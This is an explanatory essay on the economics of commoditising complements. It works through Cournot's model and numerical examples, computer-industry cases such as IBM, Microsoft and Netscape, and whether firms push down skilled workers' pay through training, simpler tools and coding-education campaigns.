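# Commoditising complements: how firms and platforms can turn workers' skills into cheap inputs

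## What does it mean to commoditise a complement?

A firm that commoditises a complement tries to make something people buy alongside its product cheap and interchangeable, because customers who spend less on the complement will buy more of the product and pay more for it. The strategy is best known from the computer industry, where IBM and Microsoft each practised it, but the underlying economics dates from 1838 and began with metals. It may also apply to skilled workers, whose labour employers buy alongside tools and software, though there it matters a good deal whether anyone intended the fall in price.

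### The terms

Complements are goods or services that people buy or use together, so a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. On an island with one hotel and one ferry, visitors need both, so a cheaper crossing raises demand for rooms. In the terms of a University of Chicago glossary, the fall in price shifts the other good's demand curve to the right, which means people want more of it at every price. A substitute is something a buyer could use in place of another thing, such as a private boat instead of the ferry.

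A commodity is something that many suppliers sell and that buyers treat as the same whoever sells it, so they choose by price. Table salt comes close. If ten boat owners ran the island crossing every hour, few passengers would care whose boat they took, and the fare would fall towards the cost of running the boat. To commoditise a good or a kind of work is to turn something people already buy and sell into a commodity. In the usual reading of Karl Marx and the economic historian Karl Polanyi, to "commodify" something is to bring it into the market at all, as when common land is first put up for sale.

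A bottleneck is a part of a product or service that few can supply, so its owner can charge well above cost. The hotel and the ferry are both bottlenecks as long as there is only one of each. In *Design rules, volume 2*, Baldwin argues that the owners of the unique and essential components of a technical system split the extra value from using its parts together. On that view, everyone else on the island, including the sellers of postcards and sun cream, gets little of it.

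The owner of a bottleneck collects rent, which is income above what is needed to keep a supplier or worker in that activity. If the ferry owner would keep sailing for 10 a passenger but charges 40, the other 30 is rent. CORE Econ's *Glossary* measures rent against the next best alternative, so the same fare would include less rent if the boat could earn good money carrying freight.

### Spolsky's claim and its ancestry

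The slogan comes from *Strategy Letter V*, which Joel Spolsky, a programmer and former Microsoft product manager, published on his website, Joel on Software, in 2002. He wanted to explain why large public companies were paying teams of programmers to write open-source software, which anyone may copy and change, usually free of charge, and why shareholders would accept this.

Spolsky argued that, all else being equal, demand for a product rises when its complements get cheaper. When flights to Miami get cheaper, demand for Miami hotel rooms goes up. When the best restaurant in a small town runs a two-for-one Valentine's special, the babysitters double their rates. A seller therefore wants its complements to be as cheap as they can sustainably be. Spolsky called this lowest sustainable price the "commodity price", which arises when many competitors offer indistinguishable goods. He wrote, "Smart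 companies try to commoditize their products' complements." A company that does this can sell more and charge more. Free software made sense for companies that earned their money on something else, such as consulting or hardware.

He counted a product as a commodity only if buyers could easily switch to it from a competing one, even if it was free. He had moved hard drives from one maker's computer to another's and found that everything ran as before. But he would not change web browsers, even for a free one with every feature he wanted, because he was too used to a single keyboard shortcut.

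Spolsky cited no economists, but *Laws of Tech*, a long online essay that collects cases of the strategy, suggests he probably got the idea from *Information Rules*, a late-1990s business book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian. The dates fit, since Varian was teaching the idea by the spring of 1998, when his slides for *The Information Economy* (1998) described Microsoft's approach as commoditising PCs. Varian's 2001 survey of technology markets, *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, listed commoditising among the ways to bring down a complement's price and traced the underlying problem to the French mathematician Augustin Cournot.

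Cournot, in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), imagined that one person owned all the copper, another owned all the zinc, and the metals were used only to make brass. Each owner sets the price that suits him. When the copper owner considers cutting his price, he counts the extra copper he would sell but ignores the extra zinc, because that money goes to the zinc owner. The zinc owner reasons the same way, so both prices end up too high, and brass costs more than it would if one person owned both metals. Cournot thought it remarkable that a merger of monopolists would help buyers, which reverses the usual rule.

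The total price rises as more separate owners control the parts. Suppose sales are 100 minus the total price and production costs nothing. By Cournot's formula, a single owner of every part charges 50, two separate owners charge a total of 66.67, and nine charge a total of 90. Salinger (2008), in *Introduction to Chapters VII and IX of Augustin Cournot*, notes that this reasoning still appears in the merger guidelines that the European Commission accepted in November 2007.

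Cournot compared merger with separate ownership, but the end of the same chapter is closer to Spolsky's idea. There, many producers compete in both inputs, and one input is in limited supply. When that limit rises, the input's price falls, the other input's price rises by a smaller amount, and the finished good gets cheaper. Cournot treated this as a result about prices and didn't advise anyone to raise the limit. Varian later asked what the copper owner could do about the price of zinc.

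### A worked example

In the island example, buyers want a room and a crossing together, and the number of pairs sold is 100 minus the total price. The firm owns the hotel, and its cost is 0, since filling an empty room costs almost nothing. The ferry is the complement, and a crossing costs 10 to provide. The room price is *p* and the fare is *q*.

Start with a single ferry owner. The hotel earns *p* × (100 − *p* − *q*). Take the fare as given. The hotel earns nothing if rooms are free, and nothing again if *p* reaches 100 − *q*, because then nobody comes. Between those points its profit traces a symmetrical hump, so the best price lies halfway:

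*p* = (100 − *q*) / 2

The ferry owner earns (*q* − 10) × (100 − *p* − *q*), which is zero at a fare of 10 and zero again at 100 − *p*. Halfway between those is:

*q* = (110 − *p*) / 2

Prices settle when both equations hold, since neither seller can then gain by changing its price alone. Substituting the second equation into the first gives *p* = 22.5 + *p*/4, so *p* is 30 and *q* is 40. The total price is 70, and 30 pairs sell. The hotel earns 30 × 30 = 900. The ferry owner makes a profit of 30 on each crossing, which also comes to 900. Cournot showed that two such sellers earn equal net profits whenever each one's cost per extra unit is constant, even if one has higher costs than the other.

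If rival boats enter until the fare falls to 10, the same rule gives a hotel price of (100 − 10) / 2 = 45. The total price is then 55, so 45 pairs sell and the hotel earns 45 × 45 = 2,025.

| | Complement's price | Firm's price | Total price | Pairs sold | Firm's profit | Complement sellers' profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ferry owner | 40 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 900 | 900 | 450 |
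| Competing ferries | 10 | 45 | 55 | 45 | 2,025 | 0 | 1,012.50 |

Buyers' surplus is the total difference between what visitors would have paid and what they did pay. Visitors gain 562.50 and the hotel gains 1,125, while the ferry owner loses the whole 900. The gains exceed the loss by 787.50, all of it from the fifteen extra pairs. The change is therefore partly a transfer from one seller to another and partly new trade, which is why buyers seldom object to it.

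The fare drops by 30 and the room goes up by 15. The rise is exactly half the drop because demand is a straight line, but the two prices move in opposite directions more generally. In *Competition and Integration Among Complements, and Network Market Structure*, Economides and Salop (1990) modelled markets with several rival brands of each part. When one part had to sell at cost, the makers of the other part raised their prices, but by less than the first price had fallen, so the package still got cheaper.

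Varian points out that a firm may gain or lose by cutting its own price, depending on how buyers respond, but always gains when the seller of the complement cuts its price. At 30, the hotel is already charging its best price, so it can gain more only if the fare falls.

The result also depends on the hotel having no rivals. If other hotels opened, the price of a room would fall to 0 and the price of the package to 10, and 90 pairs would sell, but the firm that brought in the boats would earn nothing. A firm profits from a cheap complement only if it has a bottleneck of its own. Varian (2003), in *Innovation, Components, and Complements*, notes that this creates conflict whenever an industry negotiates standards, because each company wants the others' parts standardised and its own kept proprietary.

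### Why not just buy the ferry?

A single owner of the hotel and ferry would set the total price at 55, halfway between 10, the cost of a pair, and 100, the price at which nobody comes. It would sell 45 pairs and earn 2,025. When the ferries compete, the hotel earns the same amount and visitors pay the same total price.

The hotel's owner could buy the ferry instead, but the ferry's owner makes 900 from it and will not sell it for less than that income is worth. After paying that price, the hotel would have 1,125, only 225 more than at the start. Commoditising the ferry would leave the hotel 1,125 better off, minus whatever it spends on attracting rival boats. The example leaves out that spending, which could be large.

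*Laws of Tech* treats the strategy as a usually cheaper alternative to vertical integration, in which one firm combines successive stages of production. Integration takes a lot of capital and can run into competition law, whereas a company can often commoditise a single layer by giving away a design or some code. One drawback, according to the essay, is that suppliers with almost no profit cannot pay for new technology, and Apple has apparently had to make large loans to hardware makers to get the materials and manufacturing methods it wanted. Varian suggests that the quality of a system may depend on its weaker part, in which case suppliers' lack of investment could hurt the firm considerably. Competing boat owners who take 10 a passenger and have nothing left over probably won't buy a better boat, though someone who owned both businesses might.

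Ordinary cost-cutting is also different from commoditising a complement, as the ferry owner's profit shows. Suppose each room had also cost 10 to supply. By the same method, the hotel and the ferry would each have earned about 711. If the hotel then cut its cost to 0, both would earn 900, so the ferry owner would gain as much as the hotel. If the single ferry owner's cost then fell from 10 to 0, both would again gain equally, but each would earn only about 1,111, well short of 2,025, because there would still be only one ferry owner.

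### Method and motive

Commoditising a complement means stirring up competition in the other seller's market. Varian's methods include pushing for standards there, running demonstration projects, taking minority stakes in new entrants, and entering the market oneself to get it going. Varian also lists four other ways to lower a complement's price. A firm can buy the other seller, or share revenue with it under one joint price, as aircraft and engine makers do. It can also offer to cut its own price if the other seller cuts too, or "nurture" the other seller by helping to lower its costs.

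The categories overlap in practice. In 2001 Varian used Microsoft's compatibility lab for hardware makers as his example of commoditising, but two years later he classed what looks like the same programme as nurturing. Both labels fit, because a common standard lowers hardware makers' costs and also makes the makers easier to replace.

That makes it hard to infer a firm's motive from what it does. In the 1910s small American car companies and their suppliers pushed for standard parts, while Ford, which made its own, showed no interest. By the late 1920s Ford and General Motors had joined in, starting with tyres and petroleum products, which drivers buy alongside a car. This seems to fit the strategy of commoditising a complement closely, but the history that Varian relies on, by George Thompson, emphasises economies of scale and shared risk, and those might have drawn the big carmakers in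 anyway.

Spolsky explained the release of Netscape's browser code as a move to commoditise browsers, but he conceded it was more likely that managers who did not understand the technology had gone along with their programmers, who hit on a sound strategy by coincidence. A cheaper complement benefits the firm equally whether or not the firm planned it, so evidence of intent has to come from something other than the price, such as what managers wrote at the time or what they chose to spend money on.

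## Which computer firms did this, and who kept the profit?

Microsoft gained the most from commoditising its complement. It licensed its operating system, the software that runs a computer and on which other programs depend, to any maker of IBM-compatible PCs. This helped turn the PC into a commodity, while Microsoft kept the scarce part, the operating system. IBM, which had opened up the PC, got cheap add-ins but then lost control of the machine. The other well-known cases are less clear, partly because Spolsky and *Laws of Tech* mostly infer motives from results. Several can be checked against business histories and the record of the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft.

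| Firm | Its own layer | Complement | Means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, from 1981 | PCs | Add-ins and software | Published specifications | Cheap add-ins, then cheap copies of the PC |
| Microsoft, from 1981 | Operating system | PCs | Licences to many PC makers | Thin margins on PCs, high profits on software |
| DEC, 1980s | Workstations | Graphics software | Money and engineers for a shared standard | No rival controlled graphics, but hardware stayed competitive |
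| Netscape, from 1994 | Server software | Web browsers | A free browser | The browser spread, but servers sold poorly |
| Microsoft, from 1995 | Operating system | Web browsers | A free browser and payments to distributors | Microsoft won the browser market |
| IBM, around 2000 | Consulting | Business software | Money for open-source projects | Services grew, though free software's share in that is unknown |
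| Sun, from 1995 | Computers | Operating systems and other software | Java and free software | Pressure on the price of its own hardware too |

### IBM opens the PC

In July 1980 Bill Lowe, an IBM executive, told the company's top management committee that IBM could not produce a personal computer because of its culture. An internal study had found that the parts alone, bought through IBM's normal channels, would cost more than the machine's target retail price. The chief executive, Frank Cary, exempted Lowe's group from the normal rules and asked for a product within about a year. The group bought disk drives from Tandon, power supplies from Zenith, printers from Epson and the processor from Intel, and it published the specifications that other companies needed to make accessories and write software.

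Spolsky, on Joel on Software, took this as a plan to commoditise add-ins, but *The IBM PC, Part 1* (2026), a footnoted history of the launch, attributes the machine's openness to necessity as much as calculation. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) stresses the need for speed, since IBM's usual methods might have taken two or three years, by which time another company could have set the standard for office PCs. IBM deliberately invited outside firms to make add-ins, but it seems to have cared more about getting a wide choice of them quickly than about getting them cheaply.

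The PC sold a million units in three years. By 1984 IBM's PC division had revenue of more than $4 billion, which would have made it the world's third-largest computer company on its own. But the specifications that helped firms make memory cards also helped them copy the whole computer, and by March 1983 there were more than 20 "clones". IBM had kept one important part proprietary, the BIOS (a small built-in program that connects the hardware to the operating system), but this delayed the copying only briefly.

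Bresnahan and colleagues attribute IBM's loss of control over the PC to a conflict inside the company. Many observers have instead blamed its decision to buy the processor and operating system from outsiders, but they argue that IBM could hardly have entered the market in time without doing so. The mainframe and sales divisions thought the PC group was damaging IBM's reputation and taking their commissions, and by 1985 top management had put the group back under the normal procedures. IBM's new models then came out later than competitors' and at higher margins. Compaq, a clone maker, sold the first PC with Intel's 80386 processor.

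IBM then tried to replace its open PC design with a closed one. Its PS/2 range had a proprietary connection for add-in cards that did not accept older cards. In the summer of 1988 a group of clone makers, including Compaq and Hewlett-Packard, announced a rival connection that would accept them. Internal politics probably explains why IBM made poor decisions, but they cost IBM so much because its original design was open. A customer who disliked IBM's latest machine could buy a compatible one elsewhere and keep the same software.

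The US government pursued an antitrust case against IBM from the end of the 1960s until it dropped the case in the early 1980s. Werbach (2020), in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow*, argues that this pressure led to independent markets for software and personal computers. If so, IBM may have left room for other firms partly because of government scrutiny.

### Microsoft keeps the right to sell DOS

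IBM asked Microsoft to find it an operating system. In July 1981 Microsoft bought one, 86-DOS, from a small Seattle company for $50,000, having already agreed to supply it to IBM for a flat fee. IBM had not secured exclusive rights, so Microsoft could sell the same software to everyone else as MS-DOS. IBM also offered its customers CP/M-86, but it arrived only in April 1982 and cost $240, six times the price of Microsoft's system. In practice, IBM had only one supplier of operating systems, although it had many suppliers of printers.

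The licence terms are well documented, but it is harder to establish how much Microsoft foresaw. The IBM PC was not yet on sale in July 1981, and Microsoft may only have wanted to keep its options open. The evidence for the later period is better. Bresnahan and colleagues write that by the mid-1990s Microsoft's long-run goal was to dominate or commoditise every general-purpose technology in mass-market computing. They add that it kept its own standards proprietary while forcing hardware makers to use open ones.

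West (2003), in *How open is open enough?*, explains why this worked. When every PC maker uses the same operating system, their machines all run the same programs, so buyers can switch brands very easily and makers have little to set themselves apart. By the late 1990s even IBM was in a weak position. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Findings of Fact* in the Microsoft case, Microsoft charged PC makers different prices for Windows depending on how far they complied with its wishes, and IBM, which had resisted, paid more than Compaq.

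AT&T, which developed the Unix operating system, also licensed it to many hardware makers. The effect on them was similar. Four companies split most of the market for Unix workstations, and none got more than 35% of it. But AT&T fared very differently from Microsoft. Programs call on an operating system through a set of published commands, its application programming interfaces. Microsoft controlled the interfaces for Windows and supplied the only version that implemented them. Industry committees took over the Unix interfaces and several firms produced compatible versions, so nobody could charge a monopoly price for Unix.

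DEC, one of the four workstation makers, had tried something similar with graphics. It feared that Sun's proprietary graphics system would become the standard, so it gave money and engineers to the X Window System, an open-source alternative. *Laws of Tech* quotes the programmer Eric Raymond, who writes that DEC's explicit aim was to "reset the competition" and that it succeeded in shifting the contest to hardware, where DEC was strong. But Sun, IBM and Hewlett-Packard also made workstations, so DEC had cheap graphics and no bottleneck of its own to profit from.

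### Netscape's free browser and Microsoft's

Netscape's Navigator, released in December 1994, was the first widely popular graphical web browser distributed for profit. Spolsky says that Netscape gave it away to sell software for servers, the computers that send out web pages. The court record offers some support for this, because that same month Netscape's head, Jim Clark, told a Microsoft executive that the company would focus on server applications. But he also said that Netscape did not intend to succeed at Microsoft's expense, so he may have been trying to sound harmless to a much larger company.

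The plan soon changed. Spolsky concedes that Netscape was surprised to find that the telephone company MCI would pay for the browser. According to ITPro Today's *Findings of fact in the Microsoft antitrust case*, Netscape was charging for Navigator licences when Microsoft decided to give its own browser away. In June 1995 Clark's successor told Microsoft that the browser was an important part of Netscape's business. The server software never did very well, and AOL dropped it after buying Netscape.

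In late May, days before that meeting, Bill Gates sent Microsoft's executives a memo about the internet. He warned that Netscape was moving the important programming interfaces into the browser in order to "commoditize the underlying operating system". Gates was using the word as Spolsky's essay would seven years later, though he was guessing at a competitor's intentions. His fear was reasonable, because Navigator ran on more than fifteen operating systems. A program that relied only on Navigator would run on all of them, and its users would have less reason to insist on Windows. But the danger was not yet close, since Windows 98 offered programmers nearly ten thousand interfaces, while Navigator and Sun's Java together offered fewer than a thousand.

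As late as June 1995 Microsoft planned to sell its browser, Internet Explorer, in a separate package. Instead it included the browser with Windows at no extra charge. According to Spolsky, Microsoft wanted browsers to be a commodity so that it could sell more operating systems. The court accepted only part of this. It found that Microsoft might have charged nothing anyway, because customers wanted web access and IBM was about to include browsing in its own operating system for free. But Microsoft also gave up revenue and paid other companies to favour Internet Explorer over Navigator, including a bounty to AOL for each subscriber who switched. These payments were worthwhile only because they protected Windows from a possible replacement. They could not have been meant to raise demand for Windows, because a PC with Navigator on it was just as ready for the internet.

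The U.S. Department of Justice argued that Microsoft priced Internet Explorer at zero to deprive Netscape of revenue. Microsoft quoted the court's finding that Internet Explorer's arrival had given Netscape a reason to improve Navigator. Both could be true. But a firm that wants to commoditise a complement wants many sellers competing to supply it, and Microsoft was spending heavily to weaken the main independent one. It seems to have been defending its operating system more than trying to make browsers cheap.

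### IBM's consultants and Sun's computers

By around 2000 IBM was paying for open-source software and earning more of its money from advice and services. Consulting is a complement of business software, since a client that spends less on licences has more to spend on getting the software to work. Spolsky reported in 2002 that IBM's consulting division was "winning big". Bresnahan and colleagues confirm the general shift, reporting that IBM adopted open systems even for its large corporate customers and became a leader in services, which were much more profitable than its remaining niche in expensive servers. They don't estimate how much free software contributed to this.

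IBM also wanted only some software to be free. Raymond's example is Apache, a free web server program that several companies contributed to. Apache let them share the cost of competing with Microsoft's server program, and it helped IBM sell WebSphere, its own commercial software for online business. Many firms offer consulting, so IBM's scarce asset was presumably its reputation with corporate customers, which had been its main strength long before the PC.

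Sun made workstations and servers. It released a free office suite, which should have made software cheaper for people who bought its computers. It also developed Java, a language whose programs run on any machine with a suitable translating layer. Spolsky thought Java was a blunder for Sun, because a customer whose programs run anywhere doesn't need a Sun computer.

Spolsky raised the objection that Sun might have been aiming at the operating system rather than hardware. The court's findings support this, since Sun hoped that programmers would write full-scale applications in Java, which would have weakened the main reason for choosing Windows. That was a sensible goal for a computer maker that competed with Windows machines. Spolsky replied that making hardware interchangeable would still be serious collateral damage, which seems right, but his verdict on Sun was a forecast. A year later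 West was still studying Sun, along with Apple and IBM, as a firm trying to combine open-source software with some control over its own platform.

### What the successful cases had in common

A firm keeps the profit only if its own product remains hard to replace after the complement gets cheap. Microsoft's operating system remained hard to replace as PCs multiplied, but IBM's PC, DEC's workstation and, if Spolsky was right, Sun's workstation did not. This is difficult because the openness that attracts suppliers of the complement may also help the firm's competitors.

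The complement also needs many suppliers among whom buyers can easily switch. Spolsky thought this gave software companies a lasting advantage, because a small piece of code can hide the differences between two machines, but hardware makers can do little about the differences between two programs. In his example, the graphics library for Microsoft's Xbox games console worked with all kinds of video chips, which made the chips interchangeable, but no chip maker could make a hit game such as *Halo* interchangeable with another. The Xbox also showed a limit of the strategy, because Microsoft had counted on PC parts getting steadily cheaper, but their prices were already near commodity level and had less room to fall than it hoped.

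Finally, the firm should share enough about its interface for others to make complements that connect to its product, but not enough for competitors to replace the product. Microsoft told programmers how to use Windows but remained the only company that could supply it. IBM's specifications, by contrast, let other companies make both cards for its PC and clones of it. Baldwin (2022) makes the related point that a firm can hold a bottleneck in an open platform by controlling the instructions that complements need to work together.

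### Why suppliers may stop innovating

Even when the strategy works, it can leave the makers of the complement with little reason to improve their product. Farrell and Katz (2000) worked out when this happens in *Innovation, Rent Extraction, and Integration in Systems Markets*. In their model, a product has two parts, A and B, which are useless apart. A single firm, M, makes A, and several independent firms can make B. One of their examples is Microsoft's operating system and the applications that run on it.

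The model has three stages. Firms first decide whether to make B. Those that do then spend money on research, which may raise the quality of their versions. Once everyone can see the results, the makers of B set their prices, and then M sets the price of A. Each buyer wants at most one complete system, and all buyers value quality equally.

Suppose a system with a basic B is worth 100 to a buyer and neither part costs anything to produce. One firm's research has added 30 to the value of B, and the next best firm's has added 20. The second firm would cut its price to 0 to win a sale, so the leader can charge only 10, the difference in quality. A buyer who pays 10 for a system worth 130 has 120 of value left, and M charges 120 for A. In general, if *v* is the value of a basic system, *q*₁ the best improvement and *q*₂ the second best:

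leader's price = *q*₁ − *q*₂

M's price = *v* + *q*₂

The leader earns 10, which is what its research added beyond the next-best version, so it has the right incentive to do research. But M earns more when the next-best version is better. If that version's improvement rose from 20 to 28, the leader's price would fall to 2 and M's would rise to 128, although buyers would still be using the same product. M might therefore refuse to let the leader's version work with A unless the leader licensed its improvement to competitors. Such licensing would increase M's share and reduce the reward for research.

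The order in which firms set prices also matters. If M sets the price of A first, it can charge almost 130, and the leader must sell its improved B for almost nothing. Independent firms that expect this will not pay for research. Without improvements, M can charge only 100, so it would earn more if it promised in advance to charge no more than 120. Farrell and Katz assume that such promises are too hard to enforce. In reality, M would lose some sales by raising its price, so the independents would probably keep part of their gains.

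M may also make its own version of B. Farrell and Katz's 1999 draft mentions Intel, which sold processors and competed with other firms to make the motherboards that hold them. An integrated M is willing to sell its B at cost, since it can collect the value through A. Even if M's version is second best and nobody buys it, it forces the leading maker of B to charge less, which lets M charge more for A. Farrell and Katz call this an "investment squeeze".

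Their example starts with two makers of B, each trying for an improvement worth 1. A chance *r* of success costs *r*² in research. An independent firm profits only if it succeeds and its rival fails, since two successful firms would compete the price down to nothing. If the rival's chance is *s*, the firm earns *r*(1 − *s*) − *r*² on average, which is highest when *r* = (1 − *s*)/2. When both firms follow this rule, each chooses a chance of 1/3.

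If M buys one of these firms, it collects the full 1 whenever its own research succeeds. This holds even if the other firm also succeeds, because competition then makes B free and M charges more for A. M therefore earns *r* − *r*² on average and chooses *r* = 1/2. The remaining independent firm now has only a 1/2 chance of facing no successful competitor, so it cuts its *r* to 1/4.

| | Both firms independent | M owns one of them |
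|---|---|---|
| Chance of success at the firm M buys | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Chance of success at the other firm | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Gain to M and the firm it buys | 0.222 | 0.250 |
| Gain to the other firm | 0.111 | 0.063 |
| Total gain after research costs | 0.333 | 0.313 |

The purchase raises M's profit, but it nearly halves the independent firm's profit and lowers total profit, because M spends more on research that often duplicates the other firm's.

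Integration can also help. If M would otherwise take all of the independents' gains, there may be no innovation unless M makes B itself. M sells its own B at cost, which also benefits buyers where lower prices bring in more of them.

In the model, an integrated M also doesn't gain by shutting out independent firms, because it would lose at least as much on A as it earned on B. Farrell and Katz name some exceptions outside the model. For example, M might exclude a maker of B because it fears that firm will go on to make A. This is close to what the court found about Navigator. People used Navigator alongside Windows, and Microsoft feared it might one day make Windows replaceable.

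## Are skilled workers a complement in the same sense?

Skilled labour best fits the definition of a complement when a firm's customers buy its product and also pay skilled people to use it. A hospital that buys a scanner must employ someone to run it, so if radiographers' pay fell, hospitals could afford more scanners. The case is slightly different for a firm that employs the skilled workers itself, because it pays for the skill directly. It is different again for a firm that sells tools to skilled workers, because its revenue comes out of their earnings.

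### Who gains from cheap skill

An employer gains from cheap skill much as it gains from cheap electricity. A bank pays its programmers and charges its customers for banking, so the customers never buy programming separately. In the island example, an employer without competitors that pays 10 for a job instead of 40 gains the same amount as the hotel did when the fare fell by 30. A firm with close competitors would keep much less of that gain, because they could also hire at 10 and undercut its prices.

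An employer whose staff can't easily change jobs can also gain by paying them less than they would get in an open market, even if the skill is no cheaper elsewhere. The scanner maker can't do this, because it doesn't pay the radiographers. It gains only if hospitals in general can hire them for less and it has few competitors of its own. Hospitals also gain, as the island's visitors did, while the radiographers are paid less.

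Autodesk sells Maya, an animation program, to professional animators. A version that beginners could use would bring in new customers, but it would also lower animators' earnings, and so what many of them could pay for software. Customers might also become less loyal. One keyboard shortcut was enough to keep Spolsky from switching browsers, and a professional who has spent years learning Maya has many more reasons of that kind to stay. Someone who learned a program in an afternoon can easily switch to a competitor's. A firm in Autodesk's position therefore wants enough skilled people to make a large market, but it profits from the skill being hard to acquire.

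A toolmaker's customers would like the tool to be cheap and their own skill to stay scarce. *Laws of Tech* gives the example of Khara, an animation studio that supports Blender, a free alternative to Maya, because commercial licences are a burden. Consultancies that specialise in less common programming languages, such as Haskell, pay for free tools and tutorials. The tutorials may train some future competitors, but the consultancies only get work if people use the language.

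A large technology company can be in all these positions at once. Microsoft employs programmers, sells software to businesses that employ programmers, and sells programming tools to programmers. It would gain from cheap programming in the first two roles and might lose in the last, so its motives are hard to infer from its interests alone.

### Derived demand

Most employers want programming because customers will pay for what the software does. Economists call this derived demand. Anything that makes the finished product cheaper or better therefore tends to raise the pay of the people still needed to make it. Cheaper tools do this, so workers usually gain from them.

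The exception is a tool that also lets more people do the work. In Spolsky's restaurant example on Joel on Software, babysitters charge more on Valentine's Day, but parents also hire nine-year-olds. If parents were happy to hire nine-year-olds every night, babysitting would probably pay very little, however good the restaurant's offers were.

The island example shows both effects if we replace the hotel with a tool and the ferry with a skilled worker, and keep demand and costs the same. The job can be done only by this worker, who could earn 10 elsewhere in the same time (the worker's outside option). As before, the tool sells for 30, the worker charges 40, and clients buy 30 jobs.

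Now suppose the toolmaker releases a simpler tool, which anyone with an outside option of 10 can use. Competition pushes the fee down to 10. The toolmaker raises its price to 45, and clients buy 45 jobs. Workers' total pay falls from 1,200 to 450, even though the number of jobs rises by half.

Suppose instead that the tool gets better and the skill stays scarce. Each job is now worth 30 more to clients, so the number of jobs they buy is 130 minus the total price, up from 100 minus the total price. The toolmaker's best price is (130 − *q*)/2, where *q* is the worker's fee, and the worker's best fee is (140 − *p*)/2, where *p* is the tool's price. Both conditions hold when the tool sells for 40 and the worker charges 50.

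| | Worker's fee | Tool's price | Jobs | Total pay | Toolmaker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 30 | 30 | 1,200 | 900 |
| Rival toolmakers enter, skill scarce | 55 | 0 | 45 | 2,475 | 0 |
| Better tool, skill scarce | 50 | 40 | 40 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Simpler tool, open to anyone | 10 | 45 | 45 | 450 | 2,025 |
| Better and simpler tool | 10 | 60 | 60 | 600 | 3,600 |

The skilled worker loses more than the 750 fall in total pay. At the start, the worker earned 30 a job more than they could have earned elsewhere, or 900 in total, and that whole amount disappears. The newcomers don't receive it, because they earn only what they could have earned elsewhere.

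In this example the toolmaker earns more by making its tool simpler than by making it better. An improvement would have to be worth 45 a job to clients, rather than 30, to be as profitable. Improving the tool also makes simplifying it more profitable, since opening the work to everyone adds 1,125 to the toolmaker's profit with the old tool and 2,000 with the better one. As with the hotel, these results depend on the toolmaker having no competitors.

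Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model a whole economy in which AI helps some workers and replaces others. They treat AI as interchangeable with people who do work such as routine coding or translation, so these workers' pay follows the price of AI and falls as AI gets more productive. In the model, doctors, teachers and managers work with AI and can't be replaced by it, and their pay rises in line with total output. Pay rises fastest for the engineers and researchers who build AI, because other industries have to compete with AI firms to hire them.

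Their model also covers the case where a single firm controls AI and charges a high price for it. Workers whom AI can replace then lose less, because replacing them is expensive. In the table, by contrast, a high price for the tool hurts the worker, because the client has to pay for both. A toolmaker's market power can therefore protect workers or cost them money, depending on whether clients use its product instead of them or alongside them.

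### Three routes to cheap skill

A firm that wants a skill to be cheap can train more people, lower the skill needed, or make workers easier to compare.

Training increases the number of people who can do a job without changing the job itself. It takes years, and a firm that pays for it can't stop competitors from hiring the graduates, so firms have a reason to share the cost or ask schools to bear it. Unlike with the simpler tool, the newcomers may gain. Someone who moves from a job paying 10 to one paying 25 is better off, even if the new job paid 40 before so many people trained for it. Pay should also stop falling once it barely repays the cost of learning.

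The simpler tool lowers the skill needed. A firm can also do this by reorganising the work, for example by standardising a job so that output depends less on who does it. Either change may make training irrelevant. In Jackson and Kanik's model, while AI is replacing workers, the pay gap between the people who build it and the people it replaces depends only on how productive AI is, so training more or fewer people for either kind of work doesn't change the gap.

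A firm or platform can make workers easier to compare without new workers or new methods. A client who can't judge ten unknown translators may stay with a familiar one and pay extra for the reassurance. Test results or ratings let the client treat several of them as equivalent and choose by price, as passengers do with drivers on a ride-hailing app.

### The campaign to teach coding

In 2017 the writer Ben Tarnoff argued in the Guardian that technology companies were promoting coding lessons for children so that more adults would later compete for programming jobs and wages would fall. If he was right, the companies were using the training route on their own workforce, largely at public expense.

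The companies were involved in the push to teach coding in schools. Physics Today's *Reporters examine the push for coding in school curricula* (2017) reports that donors had given the non-profit Code.org more than $60 million by that summer, including at least $3 million each from Facebook, Google and Microsoft. Code.org had trained more than 57,000 teachers, and about two dozen states had changed their education laws or policies. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told a White House meeting that coding "should be a requirement in every public school" because of a huge deficit in skills. Idaho passed a law requiring computer science teaching to be "driven by the needs of industry".

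Others shared Tarnoff's suspicion. Dash (2016), in *It's more than just "teach kids to code"*, had already set out the argument that coding lessons would drive down high wages, and recalled that Apple and Google had colluded illegally over pay. But Dash still supported lessons if they taught a broader understanding of technology. Jacobin's *The Tech Education Con* (2019) later argued, without that concession, that the companies wanted to train a future workforce and pay it low wages.

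Several replies argued that the lessons had other purposes. St. Cloud State University's *teaching coding at schools is bad* (2017), a short blog post that argues against the claim in its title, said that the aim was technological literacy and that a doctor who could code would be a better doctor. Guzdial, a computer science professor then at Georgia Tech, had answered an earlier version of the charge in Politico. He agreed that jobs for the technology industry were the wrong reason to teach computing, and that Code.org's publicity had put jobs first. But he thought most of Code.org's work was not about jobs. Fewer than 12% of American high schools offered computer science, and most of those that did were in rich communities. Clubs and websites mainly reached boys who were already interested, so children without access needed lessons at school, and the industry's money was helping to provide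 them.

Other replies accepted that wages might fall. In *Re Tech's push to teach coding isn't about kids' success*, an exchange on a technology mailing list, Farber and Libert (2017) disagreed about what the public would get in return. Libert hoped that citizens who understood technology companies would regulate them better, which might make up for lower pay. Farber doubted that learning to code would give them that understanding. Evers (2017), a programmer with fifty years' experience, thought the plan to teach coding was out of date, because ordinary programming kept getting easier and computers might do much of it within a decade. Evers wanted schools to teach reasoning and problem-solving instead.

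In *An Assembly Line of Coding Students?*, Abamu (2017) asked the journalist Clive Thompson about programmers' pay. He expected ten to twenty years of fairly well-paid work. He said that only about 8% of American programmers worked in Silicon Valley, and that many of the others had steady jobs such as keeping a bank's website working. Christopher Emdin, an education professor at Columbia, objected to academies that taught poor children to "press a button and watch something jump" and prepared them for the lowest positions in the new economy. Thompson agreed that a lower tier was emerging, particularly in web page design. If so, some programmers' work could become cheap while other programmers did very well.

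### What happened to pay and degrees

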